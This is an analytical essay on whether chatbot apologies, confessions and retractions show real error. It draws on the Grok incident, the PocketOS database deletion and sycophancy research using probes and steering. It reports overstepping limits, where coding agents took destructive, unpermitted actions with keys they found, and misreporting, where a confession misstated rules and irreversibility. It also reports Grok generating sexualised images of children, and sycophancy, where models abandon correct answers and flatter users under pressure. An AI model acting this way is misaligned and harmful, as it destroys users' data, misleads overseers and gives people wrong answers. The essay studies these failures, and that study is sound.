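In late December 2025, a user of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to put two young girls in sexualised clothing, and Grok generated and posted the image. Around New Year, a user told Grok to write a heartfelt apology note explaining what had happened. Grok addressed the note to the "Dear Community" and wrote that it deeply regretted the incident, that the image violated ethical standards and potentially US law, and that safeguards had failed. It added that xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops Grok, was conducting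 a review to prevent future problems.

Another request was for a defiant non-apology. Grok wrote a note saying that some folks had got upset over an image, that it was just pixels, and that anyone who couldn't handle innovation should maybe log off. It also rewrote the apology in the voice of the Star Wars character Jar Jar Binks. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) prints the first two notes with their prompts, and complains that most news outlets covering the apology left out its prompt.

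Newsweek reported in its headline that Grok had apologised. Reuters reported that Grok blamed lapses in safeguards, and CNBC that Grok said it was "urgently fixing" the problem. The Hill's *Musk's AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* did mention that a user had asked for the apology. The Daily Beast's headline, *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images*, went further and presented the chatbot's text as an admission by the company.

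xAI itself had made no such admission. When Reuters asked for comment, xAI sent an automatic reply: "Legacy Media Lies." *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, an essay in the newsletter The Present Age, argues that the headlines made it look as though someone was taking responsibility, while the executives who had chosen to make Grok less restricted than its competitors answered no questions. Futurism's *Buck Stopper* calls it cowardly to leave Grok's notes as the only acknowledgement, and points out that xAI had occasionally commented on the chatbot's misbehaviour before.

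This is close to the misplaced responsibility that Kureha warned about, except that xAI didn't need to arrange it. Users asked for the apology and journalists passed it on. Some headlines treated the product as the responsible party, while the Daily Beast's treated it as a spokesperson for the company. In both cases, readers could think that someone had promised to act, although nobody at xAI had. Regulators were less easily diverted. Malaysia's communications authority said it would summon a company representative, according to Fortune (2026).

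Grok expressed remorse or contempt depending on which a user asked for, so its remorseful note is not evidence of regret. Some of what the note said could still be true. Despite their different attitudes, both notes mention an image that Grok had generated, and The Present Age separately reports that Grok had posted one. But the agreement between the notes isn't independent confirmation, because Grok could have taken this fact from the surrounding conversation.

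Grok's note also promised that xAI was reviewing the problem. Techdirt found no evidence of any change several days later, and cites a Wired analysis that counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes. The New York Times (2026) reported that Grok generated more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January. X then limited image generation to paying users, and the following week it said it would stop people from prompting Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. These restrictions don't show that a review was under way when Grok wrote its note, or that Grok had any way of knowing about one.

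Musk's statement was much less apologetic. On 14 January he wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok, and that it generated images only when users requested them, according to Tom's Guide's *I'm not aware of it*. Grok's note had described sexualised clothing, not nudity, so the two statements don't strictly contradict each other. But anyone who took the note as the company's position would have badly misjudged how much its owner would concede.

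### The PocketOS confession

Grok's users asked for an apology, whereas Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, asked an AI for an explanation and got a confession. PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, which can run commands as well as write text, deleted the company's live database. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* identifies the agent as Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

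The agent was working in a staging environment, where developers test software before customers use it, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume turned out to hold both the live data and the backups. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked why it had done this, the agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." It quoted an instruction never to guess and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, without checking or reading Railway's documentation. It also said it should have asked before acting on its own initiative to "fix" the credential problem.

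There is good evidence for the action itself. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, confirms that the company's system received a delete command with a valid key and carried it out, as it would have for a human programmer. The rules also existed outside the confession. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports Crane's statement that PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules on top of Cursor's safeguards. Anyone with access to those settings could compare them with what the agent wrote.

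Such a comparison suggests that some parts of the confession are inaccurate. In the long extract printed in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent quotes a rule against running destructive *git* commands unless the user requests them. Git tracks changes to code, but the agent had deleted the volume through Railway's interface. The agent argued that this was far worse than the git commands in the rule, which is fair, but it means the deletion violated the rule's purpose and not its wording. The agent also called the deletion irreversible, but Railway recovered the data about two days later.

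The omissions can in principle be checked, because a complete log of the files and pages the agent opened would show whether it had read Railway's documentation. The motives are harder to check. "I guessed" and "I decided to do it on my own" describe what was going on inside the model before it ran the command, but the agent wrote them afterwards, when the conversation already showed that the deletion had been a disaster. A model could produce the same explanation by working out what would explain the events. Neither Railway's records nor the safety rules could show whether the agent was reporting its motives or inferring them.

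Other agents have offered similar accounts of themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent made by Replit wiped a database during a freeze on changes, called this a catastrophic failure on its part and said it had panicked. The claim of panic, unlike the timing of the command, can't be checked against a database log. Fadilpašić (2026) reported that in September 2026 a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes and apologised.

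The PocketOS confession was also a poor guide to who was at fault, because the agent took so much of the blame. Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor. Financial Express' *'AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing'* reports that he had created the key for managing web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. Railway's interface required no confirmation. Deletions made through it took effect at once, while users of the dashboard had 48 hours to reverse them. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway has since removed this difference. Many people on X thought Crane had been careless to trust an agent with critical work.

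The published extracts of the confession mention none of this except the unread documentation. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* asks how anyone could expect a chatbot that had just contributed to a major mistake to assign blame accurately. Its writer adds that such a forceful confession would make him worry that the mistake was his own.

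If Magnus and colleagues are right, the agent couldn't have been sorry. Its statement that it had deleted the volume was still true, just as a bank's recorded apology for a delay can be right about the delay. Real remorse wouldn't have made its explanation reliable either. Peter Reilly came to believe under questioning that he had killed his mother, and his confession was sincere but false.

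## Does an apology or a changed answer show that the model was wrong?

Someone who reads "You're right, I apologise" is likely to conclude that the model has given up its claim and that the claim was wrong. Researchers can check both conclusions without settling whether a model can feel regret.

### From an apology to a changed claim

Alnasser and colleagues prepared 210 questions, 30 in each of seven fields: health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. A third of the questions ask for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. The researchers then wrote six kinds of objection. The user could deny the stated fact, attack the evidence for it, question the model's competence, say that the answer contradicts established knowledge, deny the model's right to give advice, or warn that the advice could cause harm. Three of these suit questions about facts, three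 suit explanations and five suit advice. Each objection has a mild, a medium and a strong version, which makes 2,310 scenarios in total.

Fourteen models produced 32,340 replies. They ranged from small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each model answered a question once and then faced every objection to that answer, so differences among its replies came from the objections, not the answer.

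One of the fourteen models, Llama 3.3 70B, also served as the judge. It labelled each reply on four layers: what happened to the claim, whose authority the reply relied on, how it treated the user, and what support it offered. Models validated the user in 85.1% of replies, for instance by praising, agreeing or apologising, and openly pushed back in only 2.3%. Yet they kept the original claim in 65.0%. How a model treated the user was only weakly related to the other three layers, which were moderately related to one another.

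Explicit apologies appeared in 32.7% of replies. Models kept the original claim in 58.7% of the replies with an apology and 68.1% of those without one. Out of 1,000 replies, about 135 contain an apology and change the claim, and about 215 change it without an apology, so 35% change it overall. Models apologised in 39% of the replies that changed the claim and 30% of those that kept it, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Seeing an apology therefore raises the probability of a changed claim from 35% to 41%.

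Alnasser and colleagues report the same association as an odds ratio of 0.66 for keeping the claim, which is equivalent to 1.5 for changing it. The 1.5 is larger because it compares apologetic replies with unapologetic ones, while a reader who has not yet seen the reply starts from the average of the two.

More than half of the changes only softened the original claim. Models softened it in 18.4% of replies, dropped it in 15.1%, and replaced it with a different one, as in the switch from London to Edinburgh, in 1.5%.

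Claims were harder to classify than apologies, for the judge as well as the human labellers. The judge agreed with an expert about the apology in 97.2% of 320 replies but about the claim in only 70.9%. Random mistakes like these make a real association look weaker, so the true ratio could be somewhat above 1.3. But reading "I apologise" may make the judge more likely to label a claim as softened, which would raise the measured ratio. A second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, reproduced the overall pattern.

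The models also differed widely from these averages. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 40%. When the user flatly denied a fact, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 22.8 percentage points more often than it usually did, while the small DeepSeek model kept its claim 25 points less often. Claude Haiku 4.5, though a leading model, was among those that gave way most.

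Some models concede so routinely that a concession is almost no evidence of whether the answer was wrong. OLMo-2 7B, an open model that Lee tested on multiple-choice questions, opened about 80% of its replies to "Are you sure?" with a concession but gave up only 19.7% of its right answers. In an informal test for TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), a presenter insisted to GPT-6 that the capital of Australia was Sydney. The model eventually said it was sorry about the back and forth but stuck to Canberra.

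Alnasser and colleagues also had two other models check the first answers to the fact questions, and about 96% were right. If a third of the replies to these questions contained an apology, as in the data as a whole, then at most one apology in eight followed an error, even if the models apologised after every error. This fraction depends heavily on the study's design, because the scripted user objected to every answer, right or wrong.

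### From a changed answer to an error

When a model changes its answer, readers want to know whether the old one was wrong. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) put questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA to two very small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. They challenged each of 159 right answers from Qwen and 164 from Llama in four ways, and did the same with 34 wrong answers from each model.

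Qwen changed a right answer to a wrong one in 41.8% of these exchanges and Llama in 43.1%. Qwen dropped a right answer without committing to another in a further 1.4%, and Llama in 8.2%. Under the same treatment, Qwen corrected only 17 of 136 wrong answers (12.5%) and Llama only 19 of 136 (14.0%).

Measuring these rates accurately requires careful grading. A simple program that searches each reply for the right answer would mark "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" correct when the right answer was Mars. Aamir and Bin Adil used another model to judge which answer each reply settled on, and this raised the measured rate of capitulation by about 18 points for Qwen and 24 for Llama.

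Suppose a user asks such a model 100 questions, it gets 60 right, and the user challenges every answer. The challenges turn 42% of the right answers wrong (about 25 of 60) and 13% of the wrong answers right (about 5 of 40). The model ends with about 40 right answers, 20 fewer than if the user had not challenged it.

The balance depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. If *p* is the share of first answers that were right, challenges spoil 0.42*p* of all the answers and repair 0.13(1 − *p*). The two are equal when

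*p* = 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.42) ≈ 0.24.

Challenging every answer does more harm than good if the model's accuracy is above about 24%. Even random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time.

The likelihood ratio is harder to calculate because it requires the share of all wrong answers that changed, and the 13% leaves out those that changed to another wrong answer. In the example, between 5 and 40 wrong answers changed, along with 25 right ones. The probability that a changed answer had been wrong could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 61%, compared with 40% before the challenge, and the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.4.

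Among the answers that changed, the old one was right 25 times and the new one 5 times. A user choosing between the two is therefore five times as likely to be right with the old answer, however many wrong answers changed to other wrong answers.

When a question has only two possible answers, this difficulty disappears, because a wrong answer can only change to the right one. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six models whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. Asking "Are you sure?" and requesting that they reconsider changed 4% to 11% of their verdicts. Telling them they were wrong and asserting the opposite changed 15% to 34%. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and their accuracy before any challenge averaged 60.4%, not much better than chance.

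Jittham reports that the flat contradiction turned a right verdict into a wrong one in 19.4% of cases and a wrong one into a right one in 6.1%. Given the starting accuracy, this implies that wrong verdicts were about half as likely to change as right ones (a likelihood ratio of about 0.5), so a changed verdict would be evidence that the first one was right. But these rates would lower accuracy by 13.3 points, and Jittham reports a fall of only 6.3. If the smaller fall and the total number of changes are both correct, the ratio is about 0.9. In either case, a changed verdict was at best a very weak sign that the first one was wrong.

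More recent models can do much better or no better. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave several models short programs to trace and asked whether a number would end up above or below a threshold, a question that again has only two possible answers. Models sometimes change their answers when nobody has objected, so Huang and Zhang also ran every exchange without the user's objection.

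When the user stated a fairly confident contrary opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Under a tentative challenge the gap was 65 points, and the model often reworked the calculation in its reply. Because no rate can exceed 100%, a 51-point gap means the model was at least twice as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one, a likelihood ratio of at least 2. Claude Haiku 4.5, given the same contrary opinion, abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones, for a ratio no higher than 0.84. On these problems, a changed answer was therefore decent evidence of an error if it came from Sonnet 4.6, but weak evidence against one if it came from Haiku 4.5.

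An apology is less directly tied to an error than a changed answer is. Alnasser and colleagues found apology rates of 39% when the claim changed and 30% when it didn't. If errors affect apologies only by leading the model to change its claim, then at those rates an apology from an ideal model, which changes every wrong claim and no right ones, would have a likelihood ratio for error of 1.3. For a more ordinary model that changes 60% of its wrong claims and 20% of its right ones, the ratio would be about 1.1. On that assumption, better decisions about when to change a claim can't raise the ratio above 1.3, so apologies would become much more informative only if the model stopped apologising for claims it keeps.

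### Larger and newer models

Aamir and Bin Adil's figures for the two small models turned out to be a poor guide to larger ones. Two months later, for *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, they tested eight models with five wordings of each kind of pushback. They had predicted that challenges would turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right at every model size. The smallest models fitted the prediction, but the gap closed as size increased.

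The table compares some of these results with Lee's, which come from multiple-choice questions with a single challenge and enough room for the models to write full replies. The last column gives the accuracy, calculated as before, above which challenging every answer does more harm than good.

| Model and study | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
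| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Aamir and Bin Adil (September) | 41.8% | 12.5% | 23% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Aamir and Bin Adil (September) | 43.1% | 14.0% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Aamir and Bin Adil (November) | 31.9% | 33.3% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Aamir and Bin Adil (November) | 18.3% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Aamir and Bin Adil (November) | 15.1% | 22.9% | 60% |
| OLMo-2 7B, Lee | 19.7% | 33.7% | 63% |
| Qwen3 4B, Lee | 13.6% | 43.2% | 76% |
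| Qwen3 8B, Lee | 12.6% | 43.1% | 77% |

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that asking a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters to double-check itself is roughly neutral, because the two rates are about equal. This slightly understates the harm, since equal rates balance out only if the model gets half of its first answers right. Qwen2.5 7B answered at least 345 of the 568 questions correctly, or 61%, so it would have lost between three and four right answers in every hundred if every answer had been challenged.

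Lee's Qwen3 models became more accurate after being challenged. The 4-billion-parameter version got 66.0% of answers right at first, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points after the challenge. It changed at least 43.2% of its wrong answers and only 13.6% of its right ones, so a wrong answer was at least 3.2 times as likely to be changed as a right one. A changed answer therefore raises the probability that the first answer was wrong from 34% to at least 62%. The format may explain part of the contrast with the trivia results, because a model that reconsiders a four-option question has only three alternatives.

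The models in the table are all far behind the frontier. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine stronger models that reason in writing before they answer. After each right answer, a scripted user made eight objections in a row, in random order, ranging from "Are you sure?" to insults and claims of expertise. GPT-OSS gave up its right answer at least once on 30 of 621 questions (5%) and GPT-5.1 on 33 of 578 (6%). Claude 4.5, the most accurate of the nine before the objections, did so on 347 of 664 (52%).

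Many of these retreats were temporary. The most common pattern in every model was to abandon the right answer for at least two rounds and then return to it. A user who accepted the first retraction would have left with a wrong answer, but might have got the right one back by continuing to complain. Li, Krishnan and Padman challenged only right answers, so their results can't show how readily the same models correct mistakes.

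A persuasive objection is a harder test. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write arguments for wrong options, then used those arguments to challenge the models' right answers. With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4% of its right answers, and across seven models the share ranged from 17.5% to 97.3%. A model that yields to an argument isn't strictly capitulating, but its new answer is just as wrong, and the user who supplied the argument may be especially inclined to believe it.

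*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models, including the newest, on 200 engineering problems about trusses, the triangular frameworks that hold up roofs and bridges. A supposed student then presented a correct solution, insisted that it was wrong, and said that friends, a professor and the textbook's answer key all disagreed with it. When the models had solved a problem themselves, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution 1.6% of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash 50.0% of the time. The rate was 12.4% for the ten proprietary models together and 34.6% for the three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

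The models were judging someone else's work, which isn't quite the same as having a user dispute their own answer. If the student were telling the truth, a professor and an answer key that both disagreed with the solution would also be real evidence against it. The researchers never asked a neutral question about a correct solution, so some of the rejections may have had nothing to do with pressure.

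The usual point of comparison for measuring improvement is the FlipFlop experiment, in which Philippe Laban and colleagues asked ten models "Are you sure?" in 2023. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average across seven tasks, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), and their accuracy fell by an average of 17%, according to Alnasser and colleagues. The tasks and challenges are too different to compare these results directly with the 1.6% figure, so the large gap doesn't show how much models have improved.

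The truss problems allow a fairer comparison, because several generations of Google's models took the same test. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 70.5% of the correct solutions under pressure, Gemini 3.8 Flash 89.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 98.5%. Over the same three models, the share of problems solved rose only from 92% to 95%, so better engineering skill doesn't explain most of the gain. The two abilities can also differ widely within one model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but confirmed only 78.0% of the correct solutions. The best current models stand by right answers very reliably on questions like these, but many models in use still don't.

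A changed answer is stronger evidence of an error when the model is more selective about which answers it changes, not merely when it changes fewer of them. Suppose one model changes 60% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones when challenged, and its successor changes 6% and 4%. The successor gives in far less often, but for both models a changed answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of the original being wrong. Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, found that a model's willingness to update does not by itself imply this selectivity. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that training against capitulation can also make a model worse at accepting genuine evidence.

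### When users choose what to challenge

A defender of the apologetic chatbot could reply that the users in these experiments are unrealistic. They are scripted to dispute right and wrong answers equally often, whereas real people mostly object when something looks wrong to them, and they are often right.

The calculation can take this into account. Let *r* be how many times more often users object to a wrong answer than to a right one, and let *k* and *c* be the rates at which challenges spoil right answers and repair wrong ones. Every wrong answer now counts *r* times as heavily as before, so objections do net harm only when the model's accuracy is above

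*rc* / (*rc* + *k*).

With the rates for the two small models, the threshold rises from 24% when *r* is 1 to 48% when *r* is 3 and 76% when *r* is 10. The model in the earlier example got 60 of its 100 first answers right, so users would have to object almost five times as often to wrong answers as to right ones for their objections to stop doing harm.

When users dispute wrong answers more often than right ones, a model's apologies can seem more informative than they are. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and users dispute 10% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. They dispute 6 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so two thirds of the disputed answers are wrong before the model replies. If the model then gives way and apologises every time, two thirds of its apologies will be for wrong answers. Its apologies will look fairly reliable to these users, although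 all the information came from the users' own judgement.

A well-informed user may have a high *r* but needs the model's concession least. Someone who doesn't know whether two medicines are safe together has no basis for choosing which answers to dispute, except perhaps how unwelcome or surprising they are. For that person *r* may be close to 1, the value assumed in the scripted experiments, or even lower.

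The problem gets worse as models become more accurate. Models got about 96% of Alnasser and colleagues' fact questions right. Even if users were ten times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, about 70% of their objections would be to right answers, because there were so many more of them. As models make fewer mistakes, users have to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones to keep the same share of their objections justified.

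Unlike the scripts, real users also often say why they disagree or suggest their own answer. If a model has said Edinburgh and the user correctly suggests London, it is much easier for the model to correct its mistake. But a mistaken user can be just as specific. Li, Krishnan and Padman tried eight objections, and naming a particular wrong answer was the most or second most damaging for every model.

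An objection that looks better supported can also do more harm. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of rebuttal and found that simple ones produced the most changes from wrong to right, while those that cited sources produced the most changes from right to wrong. Most changes in that study were for the better, as *PARROT* (2025) notes in its summary, whereas the two small models answering trivia questions mostly changed for the worse. An apology to a user who quotes a source may not settle the matter, because the model may have given way to the mere presence of a citation it had no means of checking.

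## What makes a model give way, and does a retraction show what it believes?

A model that drops a correct answer when a user objects without giving a reason has probably learned to agree during training. It might retract the answer while its internal assessment still favours it, or the objection might change that assessment as well. The retraction is informationally sincere only if the assessment has changed.

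### Training that rewards agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and traced it partly to the human preferences that developers train on. People preferred sycophantic replies to correct ones a significant fraction of the time, according to the summary in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026). The 2023 paper is still the usual source for the claim that human approval teaches models to agree.

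If a rater who thinks Edinburgh is the capital of the United Kingdom picks the reply that agrees with him, the scoring model is trained only on his choice. The data doesn't include his reason, which could be the reply's accuracy, its tone or its agreement with him, so the model can learn to reward agreement itself.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no number of comparisons can fix this, because picking the better of two replies reduces everything a rater cares about to one bit. More choices from the same raters would repeat the same bias, but developers can also change what they reward. Shapira and colleagues list several remedies researchers have tried, including artificial training examples and extra training aimed at the problem. Their method stops preference training from increasing agreement, while keeping the model's output probabilities as close as possible to those that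 ordinary training would have produced.

Some companies have made progress. On the truss problems, Google's newer models withstood pressure far better than its older ones, although we can't tell from the test which change in training was responsible.

Besides approval, the beliefs a model is trained to hold about itself can make it yield. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers compared models trained towards negative beliefs about themselves, for instance about their own worth, with models trained towards the opposite beliefs. The negative versions of Llama 3.1 changed their answers after pushback 19 to 37 percentage points more often. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B the difference was about one point or less, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

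### Reading and changing a model's internal state

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), with 4,096 numbers per list in Llama 3.1 8B. To build a *linear probe*, researchers collect these lists after many right and wrong answers and find weights that make the weighted sum of the numbers high for right answers and low for wrong ones. They can then apply the same weights to new text.

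Researchers often report a probe's quality as an AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen case of one type above a randomly chosen case of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

A probe may detect information that the model never uses. *Steering* tests for this by changing the numbers and watching what the model does. If *v* is the average internal state after right answers minus the average after wrong ones, researchers replace the current state *h* with

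*h* + *αv* or *h* − *αv*,

where *α* sets the strength. Adding *v* should make the model treat its answer as right, and subtracting it should make the model treat the answer as wrong.

### Retractions that nobody asked for

Yang and Jia used these methods to find out when models take back answers without a user objecting. They asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to name people who met a condition, such as a politician born in a particular city or a child of a celebrity's parent. They kept a wrong answer only if the model contradicted it when asked separately, as with Hillary Clinton's birthplace. Then they placed the answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue.

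The models retracted between 1.5% and 26% of these wrong answers, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B retracted 53%. They seldom retracted right answers. About half the answers to the birthplace questions were wrong, but 90% of Llama 3.1 8B's retractions were of wrong answers, so it was about 9 times as likely to retract a wrong answer as a right one. For the 70B model, the ratio was about 10. An unprompted retraction from either model was therefore strong evidence of an error, but the lack of one was only weak evidence that the answer was right.

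The models let many mistakes stand that they had the knowledge to correct. They might have internally registered these answers as wrong without writing so, or they might have treated them as right at that moment. Yang and Jia trained probes on 2,400 answers, half of them wrong, to unrelated trivia and science questions. On the models' own answers, these probes separated right from wrong poorly but predicted much better which answers the models would retract. Ordinary measures of uncertainty hardly predicted retraction, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.53. The models mostly treated an answer such as "Hillary Clinton" as good while writing it, rather than concealing a doubt.

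Steering confirmed that this momentary belief affects behaviour. When the researchers pushed it towards "wrong", the models retracted more than 70% of their answers, and when they pushed it towards "right", almost none. But steering didn't make the models better at telling wrong answers from right ones. When pushed towards "wrong", Llama 3.1 8B retracted 93% of its wrong answers about birthplaces and, by calculation from the published figures, about 87% of its right ones. These retractions matched the model's altered internal state but were almost no evidence that an answer was wrong.

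Part of the effect came from whether the model continued writing. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B stopped right after the name in 74% of the birthplace cases. Steering towards "wrong" reduced this to 0.2%, so the model usually went on to mention facts such as a birthplace, which could expose the mistake. Adding the word "is" after the name, which forced the model to continue, raised the share of wrong answers it retracted from 26% to 57%. The wording of the question also mattered, as the model retracted 46% of its wrong answers when the question began "Can you name" but only 6% when it ended "Just name one."

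Steering also changed the information the model carried from the answer to later words. When Yang and Jia copied only this information from a steered run into an unsteered one, with "is" added, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 98% of its wrong birthplace answers. Copying only how strongly the model attended to the answer barely changed the rate.

Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples labelled correct or incorrect made its internal belief follow the truth more closely, and it then retracted 85% of its wrong birthplace answers. But it also retracted more right answers, so the likelihood ratio (how many times more likely it was to retract a wrong answer than a right one) fell from about 9 to 3.6. On questions about celebrities' parents, the ratio rose from about 3 to 9.

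In these experiments, unprompted retractions were mostly sincere in the informational sense, because they depended on the model treating its answer as wrong. The evidence is more limited outside short factual questions. On 188 arithmetic problems that Llama 3.1 8B had got wrong, the model reached the correct result in 38% of cases when steered towards "wrong" at the point of the mistake. It also did so in 18% when steered the other way, so some of the improvement probably came from disturbing the calculation.

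### Retractions under pressure

This result doesn't carry over to retractions that follow pushback. Yang and Jia found that disbelief leads to retraction when nobody has objected. Once a user objects, the objection is a second possible cause, and a model could write "I was wrong" without disbelieving its earlier answer. Kelley's principle of discounting a statement when another cause is visible applies here too.

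Aamir and Bin Adil looked for the effect of the objection itself. They took questions on which a model kept its right answer after one kind of pushback but switched to a wrong answer after another kind. For each question, they compared the model's internal states at the end of the two objections, before it began to reply. They averaged the differences to get a "capitulation direction", which they tested on questions left out of the calculation.

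They had found no usable direction in two small models, and this time none of the five models with 3 billion parameters or fewer reached the minimum AUROC of 0.70 they had set. But Qwen2.5 7B reached 0.78, Qwen2.5 14B 0.72 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.71. The larger models therefore contain something that partly predicts capitulation before the first word of the apology.

The researchers then removed the direction from the model's internal states at every layer. Qwen2.5 7B reversed 13.0% of its right answers, down from 17.8%, so about three quarters of the reversals remained. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the direction had no detectable effect. They didn't try this on the 14B model.

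Another problem is that the two states in each pair always followed different kinds of objection, so the direction may partly reflect the user's wording. This is less worrying because when the researchers calculated a separate direction for each kind of objection, all of them pointed broadly the same way. But the study didn't measure whether the model still treated its first answer as true when it gave way, which is what informational sincerity depends on.

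Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, comes closer to measuring this by separating a user's stance from any answer the user supplied. The test used 200 trivia questions, of which Qwen2.5-7B had first got 119 right and 81 wrong. When asked to answer again, the model corrected none of its wrong answers and changed 5 right ones to wrong. When told only "I think that's wrong", it corrected 12 and changed 71 right answers to wrong. Supplying the correct answer without saying the model was mistaken led it to correct 57, and supplying a plausible wrong answer in the same neutral way led it to change 77 right answers to wrong. The objection alone made the model's answers unstable, while a supplied answer influenced what it changed them to.

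The model corrected none of the 81 wrong answers in a fresh chat, or when offered the option to abstain. It abstained on 94% of those questions, but also on 62% of the questions where it had given the right answer and kept it. When given the correct answer, it corrected between 75% and 95% of the wrong ones, depending on the phrasing.

Tran also tracked four signals that researchers commonly treat as confidence:

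- the confidence that the model states in words,
- the probability it assigns to the words of its answer,
- a probe trained on its first answers and then left unchanged,
- the probability that it calls its own answer true when asked.

These signals often moved in different directions. When the user asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, its stated confidence fell while the probability it assigned to its wording rose. The probe's output rose by about 0.32 on a 0-to-1 scale for wrong answers that the model kept. After a follow-up message, the output seemed to track the answer the model was keeping more than the true answer. This held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B but not for four other models. Still, it is a reason not to treat a probe's output after pushback as a direct reading of belief.

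The fourth signal gives the best evidence of insincere capitulation. On 30 questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave up a right answer after the user rejected it and proposed a wrong one. The probability it assigned to its current answer being true fell by 0.85 on average, to an average of at most 0.16, so the model mostly rated its new answers as false. Across all the questions, this signal still separated right answers from wrong ones after the user intervened (AUROC 0.86). These results come from one model and a small number of answers, but Lee also cites several studies in which the correct answer is often still present inside a sycophantic model.

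Other capitulations may involve a real loss of confidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then gave each model advice from an imaginary second model, along with that second model's stated accuracy. The first model could see its original answer in only some trials.

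Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Seeing the first answer raised the model's confidence even when the advice it received was blank, which is a bias towards its own earlier choice. But when the first answer was hidden, contrary advice lowered its confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' theorem would justify, while its response to supporting advice was nearly ideal.

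For example, a model that is 80% sure of an answer hears that an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63,

so it should keep its answer. A fall 2.6 times as large would take it to about 0.37, and it would switch. An ideal reasoner choosing between two options switches only when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser was right half the time, which is no better than a coin, Gemma should have switched only below 50% confidence. It switched more often than not up to 77%.

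A model that can see its own answer, as in an ordinary chat, is less likely to change it, but it still gives disagreement too much weight. Kumaran and colleagues found that contrary advice had twice the influence it should have had, even after they accounted for the effect of seeing the answer. The advice was presented as coming from a model with a known accuracy, so a user's unexplained doubt might affect a model differently.

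Kumaran and colleagues' results don't show that Gemma's changes of mind were sincere, like those of a person who comes to believe their own false confession. They measured confidence as the probability of choosing each option, which is almost the same thing as the answer. The probability of the first answer would also fall in a model that had only learned to pick whatever an adviser recommends. Asking separately whether the new answer is true, as Tran did, is a better test.

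### Room to reconsider

Much of this evidence comes from models that had to answer in a few words. Lee found that a challenge can do harm or good depending on the length of the model's reply. He asked multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and ARC, a set of science questions. He then objected with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and let the model write a reply before recording its final choice. Replies were limited to either 96 tokens (roughly 70 words) or 1,024 tokens, except that OLMo-2's short limit was 256.

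| Model and questions | Right answers spoiled, short → long | Wrong answers repaired, short → long | Change in accuracy after the challenge, short → long |
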